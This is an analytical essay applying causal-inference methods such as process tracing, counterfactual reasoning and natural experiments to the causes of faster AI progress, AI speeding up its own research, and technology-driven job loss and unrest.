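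Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks fits the timing better. Laboratories could have rewarded correct sums and working programs before they trained models to write out long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was so good at software engineering that some observers suspected it had been trained this way.

Ordinary models' scores did start rising faster that spring. In Epoch AI's later table of scores, Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scored 126.5, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 from almost a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 less than four months later, a pace of about 11 points a year. GPT-4.5, also an ordinary model, scored 137.6 in February 2025.

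But progress in the spring may look fast only because the year before was slow. The frontier rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the earlier trend of 8 points a year would have added about 10. In December 2024, o1 became the first model to score above a line drawn from GPT-4 at that pace. This suggests that ordinary models were catching up after a lull and that the unusual progress came from reasoning models. If GPT-4 was itself ahead of the trend, however, the line is too high.

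DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base model as its ordinary model, V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The 6.6-point gap equals ten months of progress at the earlier pace. This is close to a smoking gun for the claim that training a model to reason can raise its score substantially. It doesn't show that such training explains what happened at the frontier, especially before September 2024.

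In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data well. This also supports the view that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but it can't show whether the cause was their long written reasoning or the heavier reinforcement learning that came with it. WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no speed-up, is consistent with any explanation in which models improved most at what laboratories trained them to do.

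Better data is one such explanation. Laboratories seem to have devoted a growing share of their training data to software engineering, which would raise scores on METR's tasks in particular. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could lengthen its time horizon by collecting prompts on machine learning and cybersecurity, since METR had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths and one or two more successes would make a large difference. Training on such data may have inflated some time horizons, but it can't fully explain the speed-up, because Epoch AI found a larger one on the ECI (90%) than on METR's benchmark (40%).

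There is less evidence that more computing power caused the jump. It should have helped on WeirdML V2 too, and training compute had grown little, according to the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-4.5 was among the largest models of its time, yet it scored five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. Compute could still have contributed indirectly by making the base models good enough for reinforcement learning to work.

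### Updating the odds

To combine these clues, we treat each of the five explanations as the hypothesis that its factor contributed the most to the extra progress by early 2025. Only one of these hypotheses can be true, and we start with all five equally likely. The ratios in the table below are assumptions, and each compares an explanation with "more computing power".

| Explanation | Pattern of record scores | R1 compared with V3 | No speed-up on WeirdML V2 | Product | Probability |
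|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Reasoning models | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 55% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 28% |
| Better data | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10% |
| More computing power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% |

Reasoning models and earlier reinforcement learning have the same ratio in the column on record scores because the early break favours one and the separate lines favour the other. The ratios for WeirdML V2 are small because its early record is short.

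Reasoning models are the most probable cause, but only twice as probable as earlier reinforcement learning. Fairfield and Charman express ratios in decibels, and two to one is about 3 decibels, which in sound is roughly the smallest change in volume that people notice. The lead also depends on one doubtful number. Someone who gives more weight to the early break might lower the ratio for reasoning models from 2 to 0.5, which would reduce the probability of reasoning models to 24% and raise that of earlier reinforcement learning to 47%.

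The date of the break and the fit of the separate lines count as one clue in the table because both come from the same record-setting models. R1 and V3 never held the record, so they add new data, though the index scores them on many of the same benchmarks.

Ignoring this overlap produces false confidence. Suppose separate lines are three times as likely to fit well if reasoning models caused the jump as they are if earlier reinforcement learning did. An analyst who finds a good fit on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index might multiply 3 × 3 × 3 to get 27, which raises even odds to a probability of 96%. But all three include models such as o1 and o3, and the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, so a model that does well on one measure can be expected to do well on the others. If the second and third measures each add a ratio of only 1.2, the product is 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 4.3,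 and the probability is 81%.

The same mistake can favour the other side. Three of the four estimated dates in the earlier table come from METR's data, so the two that fall before September 2024 are not independent evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

Even correct odds would not measure the size of the effect. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, the method can show how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect. For example, a 55% probability that reasoning models contributed most doesn't mean that they contributed 55% of the extra progress.

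### What the laboratories know

The laboratories' internal records could settle most of this. Training logs would show how much compute went into each stage of each model, and therefore whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unusually heavy reinforcement learning. Internal ablations would show how much that training raised its scores compared with a copy trained without it. Dated records of decisions would show what the laboratory expected when it paid for the training, and whether a rival's release prompted the decision.

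If the logs showed hardly any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before September 2024, that explanation would fail a hoop test. If they showed a lot, the ablations would still have to show that the training helped.

Little of this is public. DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025 and reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a base model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The result shows how strong the method can be, but DeepSeek was catching up at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have released no comparable account of their models from early 2024.

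Outsiders may be able to learn even less in future. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. If laboratories generally hide what would help competitors, the public record will be skewed towards causes that everyone already knows about.

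Finding no published record that a laboratory used a method is therefore only weak evidence that it did not. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats an example from the literature in which someone feels in a pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that there is none, because the person would almost certainly feel any coins. A search of published papers is much less thorough. If a laboratory that used reinforcement learning early had only a 10% chance of disclosing it, finding no disclosure would be 90% as likely if the laboratory had used it as if it had not, a ratio of 0.9. A hidden method would probably leak eventually as staff change jobs, so the lack of disclosure becomes stronger evidence as years pass. However, a leak may reveal that a method existed without showing how much it mattered.

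Statements by companies need similar care. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as "this source said X" and ask how probable the statement would be under each explanation. A company that sells reasoning models has a motive to credit them with the speed-up whether or not they caused it. If the chance of such a statement is 90% when the models caused the speed-up and 60% when they didn't, the likelihood ratio in favor of the models is only 1.5.

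Hindsight also distorts the list of possible causes. People began to look for reinforcement learning in Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly because the model was surprisingly good at programming, so its programming skill can't also confirm the idea. TASO advises that the more a researcher changes an explanation to fit conflicting evidence, the more important it is to test new implications. Moving the cause from reasoning models to earlier reinforcement learning is a large change. The revised explanation implies, for instance, that ordinary models released in early 2024 should have improved more at checkable programming tasks than at writing essays.

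Documents written before the speed-up avoid some of this bias. A February 2024 memo assigning chips to reinforcement learning on programming problems would be better evidence than an interview given two years later, because the memo's author couldn't have known that progress was about to speed up.

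## Judging what would have happened otherwise

A memo can show why a laboratory paid for a method, but not what the laboratory would have done if nobody had thought of the method. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) argues that without an experiment there are only two ways to test whether a factor C caused an event E. A researcher can look for similar cases that lack C, or imagine this case without C and ask whether E would still have happened. With one episode and one suspected cause, the degrees of freedom (cases minus causes minus one) are 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the researcher has to add real or imaginary cases.

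Many historians reject imaginary cases. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. But Fearon points out that a regression also depends on a counterfactual. Reading a link between party membership and votes as causal assumes that if the Democrats had been Republicans, they would not have differed systematically in the other things that affect votes. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), says factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

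### Rules for altering the past

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for such arguments in 1996. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, discusses them one by one. Two of them concern agreement with established knowledge, one with theories and the other with statistics, so they reduce to five rules:

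1. Specify the change and the outcome it is supposed to affect.
2. Alter as few well-established facts as possible.
3. State the principles that lead from the change to the outcome, and check that they are compatible with it and with one another.
4. Use only principles that agree with what researchers already know.
5. Work out what else those principles imply, and check it against the real world.

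The first rule is harder to apply than it looks, because what would have happened without something depends on why it was missing. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread. If he hadn't gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

The third rule caused a dispute about railways. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed in 1964 that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, and suggested that Americans might have invented the petrol engine sooner. The social theorist Jon Elster thought this argument self-defeating, because a theory good enough to predict earlier cars would presumably also predict railways. By this standard, we may consider fewer counterfactuals as our theories improve.

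Fearon rejects that standard. He thinks a counterfactual can remove even an event that was bound to happen, as long as removing it would not force other changes that also affect the outcome. Such a change is "cotenable" with the remaining facts. Some scholars, for example, blame the First World War on the generals' faith in attacking first. A critic replied that leaders who believed in defence would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. Removing the belief while leaving the rest of 1914 unchanged is therefore questionable.

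Small changes usually pass this test more easily. "OpenAI releases o1 six months later" is easier to assess than "nobody ever tries reinforcement learning". Jack Levy, another political scientist, also favours small, easily imagined changes and predictions about the near future. But Virmajoki is right that a far-fetched change can still identify a cause, although it is harder to judge because few real cases resemble it.

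A factor can also pass the test without being an interesting cause. According to Pascal, if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and history would have taken another course. By that reasoning, her nose may have been necessary for the First World War. Fearon answers that her nose made the war no more likely than countless other histories. Similarly, the speed-up of 2024 might not have happened if OpenAI's founders had never met, but their meeting did little to make a speed-up more likely in 2024 than in 2022 or 2027.

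### Detailed alternatives seem likelier

People can follow all these rules and still misjudge the probabilities. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked experts how likely peaceful and violent endings had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some experts first divided the violent endings into smaller groups, according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. They considered violence more probable than did the experts who judged all violent endings together, and their probabilities for peace and for the violent endings added up to more than 100%. Experts who judged whether the West's rise to dominance had been inevitable showed the same tendency.

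As an invented example, an expert might give violent endings as a group a 25% chance. Asked about them separately, she gives 12% to a minor clash, 10% to a larger local war, 8% to a conventional war beyond the Caribbean and 5% to a nuclear war. These add up to 35%, which brings the total to 110% with her original 75% for peace. Scaling all the estimates down to total 100% leaves violence at about 32%, well above her original 25%.

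Someone who lists five teams that might have invented the Transformer will therefore tend to conclude that one of them would have. Listing five ways the field could have got stuck has the opposite effect. A partial remedy is to describe both possibilities in equal detail, make their probabilities add up to 100%, and compare them with an estimate made without breaking the question into scenarios. Imagining more scenarios won't help by itself. Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the more open-minded experts, who were better forecasters on the whole, were also more prone to inflating probabilities in this way.

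### Would progress have stalled without the Transformer?

The claim that progress would have stalled without the Transformer fails the first rule, because "without" could mean that the Google researchers who published the design in June 2017 worked on something else, that nobody ever thought of it, or that such networks didn't work. The first possibility requires changing little history. "Stalled" also needs a definition, such as a delay of ten years in reaching the performance that GPT-4 achieved in March 2023.

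Without the Transformer, laboratories would plausibly have got less out of each chip. An LSTM processes a text one word after another, which leaves much of a modern chip idle during training, while a Transformer processes all the words of a passage at once.

The experiments described earlier suggest that an LSTM needs about six times as much compute as a transformer in small runs and, by a long extrapolation, about 350 times as much at 2023 budgets. If compute had still quadrupled every year, laboratories would have made up a sixfold disadvantage in 1.3 years and a 350-fold one in 4.2 years, so progress would have been seriously delayed but hardly stalled.

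The weak point is the assumption that laboratories would have spent as much on compute without the Transformer. They raised their budgets partly because larger Transformers kept performing better. If LSTMs had improved less with size, investors might have paid for fewer chips, and the delay would have been longer.

Other assumptions make the delay look too long, since the calculation supposes that nobody would have invented the Transformer later or found anything else better than an LSTM. Image recognition did have an alternative. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that convolutional networks, an older design, matched Transformers at similar training budgets. Language is a different problem, but Morris's example of a rival network that caught up after a year of adjustments suggests that substitutes exist there too.

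### Whether an idea would have come, and when

Independent discoveries in the history of science are another kind of evidence about substitutes. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or teams, 51 involved three, and 34 involved between four and nine. Merton argued that even when a discovery has a single author, others would often have made it too if they hadn't abandoned their work once someone else published.

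The ideas behind the Transformer were already known. Researchers had added attention, its central component, to recurrent networks such as the LSTM in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation network that combined attention with convolution instead of recurrence. Someone else would therefore probably have built something similar.

The timing is much less certain. According to the psychologist Dean Simonton, only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, while about a third were spread over ten years or more. A ten-year delay matters little to the history of calculus, but in AI it would have postponed every language model of the past few years. If we guess that other teams had a one-in-three chance of inventing the Transformer in each year after 2017, the average wait would have been three years, with a 13% chance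 of waiting more than five. The original inventors would then deserve credit for bringing the idea forward by about three years, rather than for everything laboratories later built with it.

Lists of multiples also can't show how often an idea has a second inventor, because they leave out the ideas that had only one. A rough correction is to assume that many people each have a small chance of finding an idea. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of triple to double discoveries is a third of the average number of finders. Merton counted 51 triples and 179 doubles, which gives an average of 3 × 51/179, or 0.85. At that average, 43% of possible ideas would have no finder, 36% would have one, and 21% would have two or more. So only 37% of the ideas that somebody found would have had a second finder.

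This figure is probably too low for Merton's purpose, since the distribution doesn't allow for rivals who stop work once someone else publishes. It still shows that hundreds of multiple discoveries are compatible with a large role for chance. The number of multiple discoveries also depends on how broadly we describe an idea. The exact design of 2017 might have had only one inventor, even though "a network based on attention" would have had several.

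### If compute had grown more slowly

Budgets were the doubtful part of the Transformer counterfactual. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what happens to METR's time horizon when compute grows more slowly. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ·Eᵏ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A·C is "effective" compute. E is the compute a laboratory uses for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, but a positive β makes each further improvement harder to find.

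Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to Eᵏ/Aᵝ. If E grows steadily, this rate settles down only once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Algorithms then improve k/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. Let γ be the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

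growth of the time horizon = γ·(1 + k/β)·growth of compute

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was also constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a value of about 0.95 for k/β at OpenAI, which together give a multiplier of 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR originally measured. If compute only doubles every year, doubling the time horizon takes 13.6 months.

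One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 without the slowdown. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

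Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a recipe but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, or 95% after a correction for how each model divided its compute between size and data. The gains leveled off somewhat at the top of the range, and allowing for this lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. However, a good fit within two families does not show where better algorithms come from.

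The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the possibility that AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips. When they add human researchers to the equation, with a weight of 0.67 against 0.33 for compute, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The conclusion holds up only because they assume that staff grows at its usual 1.6-fold a year. With the same weights, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, a laboratory could avoid any slowdown by expanding its research labour 6.7-fold a year. No company could hire people that fast, but it might add AI researchers that fast if they were good enough.

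Newer data also cast doubt on the starting facts. METR later estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With a multiplier of 0.89, compute would have had to grow almost ninefold a year to produce this, but training compute has grown by an estimated four- or fivefold a year. Either the multiplier has risen or something besides compute has contributed.

The effects of a slowdown in compute growth would also depend on its cause. If investors lost confidence, laboratories would probably cut both chips and staff, but if there were too few power stations, they might spend the money on researchers or data instead. "Compute grows half as fast" therefore covers several counterfactuals, and the model fits a loss of investor confidence better than a shortage of power stations.

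### Does AI speed up its own development?

AI might itself have contributed to faster progress. To judge how much, we need to imagine the same laboratories working without it. Speeding up one task helps only in proportion to the time that task takes. If it takes a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes 30% of research time and AI makes coding five times as fast. A 100-hour project then takes 70 + 30/5, or 76 hours, which is a speed-up of 1.32. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.43.

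Research also needs chips, so with the weight of 0.67 for labour used above, a speed-up of 1.32 raises research effort by a factor of only 1.2. If AI then stopped improving, this one-off improvement in tools would leave algorithms about 19% more efficient than they would otherwise have been, but it would not permanently speed up their progress. At the 3.5-fold yearly progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a 19% gain takes less than two months.

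Even the first step is difficult to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

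METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and many participants held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so the trial missed much of the work it was supposed to measure.

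If AI tools were still slowing down expert programmers in early 2025, they are unlikely to have caused the speed-up in AI progress in 2024. But the programmers in the trial were not AI researchers, and laboratories may have had better internal tools.

The evidence for 2026 comes largely from the laboratories and from self-reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects much of it. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, according to the company's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that its average engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's human researchers 64%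 of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

None of these numbers measures how much sooner a new model arrived because of AI. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI makes long programs easy to write. The fourfold gain relies on each employee's estimate of what would have happened without AI, and METR's programmers got that kind of estimate wrong by about 40 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The share of decisions on which Mythos Preview did better is more informative about ability, but people still chose which decisions to compare.

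### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Better models have to improve algorithms enough to produce a still larger gain in the next round. The strength of the loop is a product of three numbers:

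strength = return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

The acceleration sustains itself if the strength of the feedback exceeds 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in compute raises the ECI by 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. For the acceleration to sustain itself under these assumptions, each ECI point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

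They compare this threshold with recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had firmly established that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. On these figures the loop is not self-sustaining, because that would have required an almost twelvefold total gain.

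But the result is sensitive to the return to research. Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The next table shows the strength of the loop under each assumption, treating every productivity gain as if it built up over the same 16 points.

| Productivity gain | Strength if algorithms improve 3× a year | Strength if they improve 10× a year |
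|---|---|---|
| 1.4×, low end of METR's survey | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2×, high end of METR's survey | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4×, Anthropic's staff | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination puts loop strength above 1, and it relies on a self-reported gain that is probably inflated. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster, the return on it was lower and the threshold was higher. A loop strength below 1 is therefore the better estimate for the whole period.

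The 9% gain per point is an average, so it is a less reliable guide to the present. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Eliminating the compute used by that step would halve the total, after which the other step would limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and less in inventing new network designs. Progress on benchmarks for AI research could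 then accelerate sharply while AI's usefulness elsewhere in the economy grew much more slowly.

A laboratory could measure part of this directly by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. As a simpler substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR's programmers misjudged their own speed even after finishing the tasks, so the managers' estimates may also be wrong. A laboratory that relied on them would do well to check them by running the experiment with at least a few teams.

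## Testing whether new technology causes job loss and unrest

Even if AI speeds up research inside a laboratory, it may change little outside. To claim that a new technology will cause an upheaval is to claim that it can do a job, that employers will adopt it, that workers will lose their jobs or never get hired, that those workers will feel wronged, and that enough of them will act together. Each of these claims needs its own test, because evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next.

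| Link | What would test it | Why the next link may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on the real tasks of a job | Employers may distrust the technology or find it too expensive |
| Adoption | Records of which firms use it, and for what | Cheaper output may raise demand, so firms keep their staff |
| Job loss | Employment where firms adopted it, compared with similar places where they did not | People may find other work |
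| Grievance | Surveys of people who lost work and of similar people who kept it | People may move away or be unable to organise |
| Collective action | Riots, strikes or votes in places where the technology spread to different degrees | |

If each of the five links had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But unrest can occur without all of them. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI, before AI had replaced many of them.

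### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history, began in Kent in August 1830. Over the next two years, farm workers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking. Many of them attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five.

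Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farming surveys of the time, and counted the riots in each of 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. In a regression that controlled for population density, the share of farm workers and several other factors, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

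The link between threshing machines and riots could be misleading in either direction. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would make machines look less provocative than they were. Something else, such as a harsh landlord, could have led to both machines and riots. The records are also very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mention a machine in only 36 of them.

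Caprettini and Voth therefore needed an instrument, something that affected the number of machines but had no other influence on riots, and they chose the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on the heavy clay soils of Britain. A parish with nothing but heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.214 fewer riots. If soil influenced riots only through machines, then

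effect of one machine = effect of soil on riots / effect of soil on machines = −0.214 / −0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

The weak point is the assumption that soil affected riots only through machines. Wheat farming might also have affected wages or winter work in ways unrelated to machines. In support of the assumption, Caprettini and Voth show that parishes with heavy and light soil had similar populations, occupations, spending on poor relief, and levels of unrest before 1830. But because soil had such a small effect on the number of machines, even a small violation of the assumption would change the estimate a lot. If heavy soil prevented 0.1 riots per parish for some other reason, the estimated effect of a machine would fall from 6.5 riots to about 3.5.

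The estimate also looks too large. An average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so at 6.5 riots each, machines would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. Unrecorded machines don't explain the excess, because if each recorded machine stands for several real ones, the effect of each real machine shrinks in proportion. Chance might explain it, since the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 10 riots per machine. At the low end, machines would account for about 60% of the riots, while the simple regression implies only about 7%. The study is good evidence that threshing machines led to riots, but the size of their contribution remains very uncertain.

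Caprettini and Voth also test some of the steps by which machines could have led to riots. They report winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread, compared with 5.5% elsewhere. (Their table gives an average winter rate of 12.8%, so these two figures are probably the excess of winter over summer unemployment.) Machines had no effect on summer unemployment, as one would expect if they replaced winter threshing. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where workers could more easily find other jobs, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These last two comparisons don't use the soil instrument, so they are less reliable.

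The study explains where the riots happened better than when. Farmers had been buying threshing machines in growing numbers since 1810, but the riots came in 1830, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Unrest also spread from parish to parish. If riots in parishes with machines set off riots in neighbouring parishes without them, the comparison understates how much unrest the machines caused.

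### Robots and votes

People with a grievance can also vote for radical change. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen examined whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the American presidency in 2016. They compared how the Republican share of the vote had changed since 2012 in local labour markets with more and fewer new robots. This is a form of difference-in-differences:

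effect = change where the technology spread − change where it did not

If the Republican share rose by four points in areas with many new robots and by one point in areas with few, the estimated effect is three points. Subtracting the earlier vote removes lasting differences between areas, such as a long Republican tradition, and subtracting the change in areas with few robots removes the national swing. The estimate is valid only if both groups of areas would have changed equally without the new robots. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' votes moved in parallel before the robots arrived, but this doesn't guarantee that they would have kept doing so.

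Frey and his co-authors also used an instrument, the spread of robots in European industries, which reflects advances in robotics rather than the politics of American towns. They found that Trump gained more where robots had spread, even after accounting for import competition and offshoring. They calculated that if robot use had not grown in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

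A small effect would have been enough to change the result. Trump won the three states by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, so Clinton would have won all of them if 0.4% of voters had switched sides. Anything else that moved so few votes could equally be said to have decided the election. Areas with many robots also tend to be old manufacturing areas, whose voters may have liked Trump's message for reasons that the controls for trade don't fully capture.

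### A 19% gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or assist with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

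Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations can't explain it. The gap is larger in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where they use it to assist workers. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) similarly finds that job-finding and job-switching fell more among workers with high exposure to AI in occupations where employers had adopted it.

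Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as early signs, not estimates of what AI caused. One reason is that young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by the end of 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to pre-pandemic levels can't explain them.

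Another reason is education. The gap between the most and least exposed groups is 18 percentage points in a regression without controls, but nine when the regression controls for the share of graduates in each occupation. If the pandemic harmed graduates' skills, education is a confounder and nine is the better figure. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer to the truth.

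The ADP firms may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in their records but two points in a large national survey, and the survey result was indistinguishable from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

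Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI diagnosis is flawed and point to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the 18-point gap hardly changed. This is only moderate evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

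### AI or remote work?

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation because it spread in many of the same occupations. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced ones, and managers find them harder to supervise from a distance, so remote firms may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The correlation between occupations' ranks for AI exposure and for remote work was 0.77.

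Researchers estimated how much junior workers' share of new hires fell for each standard deviation increase in exposure. They tested the two explanations separately, then together in one regression.

| Exposure | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |

When the analysis includes both AI and remote work, most of AI's apparent effect disappears, while most of remote work's effect remains. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that had not.

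When two causes overlap this much, a regression tends to attribute their effect to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by what employers offered in job advertisements, but AI by what language models could in principle speed up. They simulated the problem by adding random errors to the AI measure. Even when the errors varied as much as the measure itself, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only about 5% of simulations. But the real errors may not be random. Two occupations with the same exposure score can differ greatly in how much employers have adopted AI, and those differences may be related to remote work.

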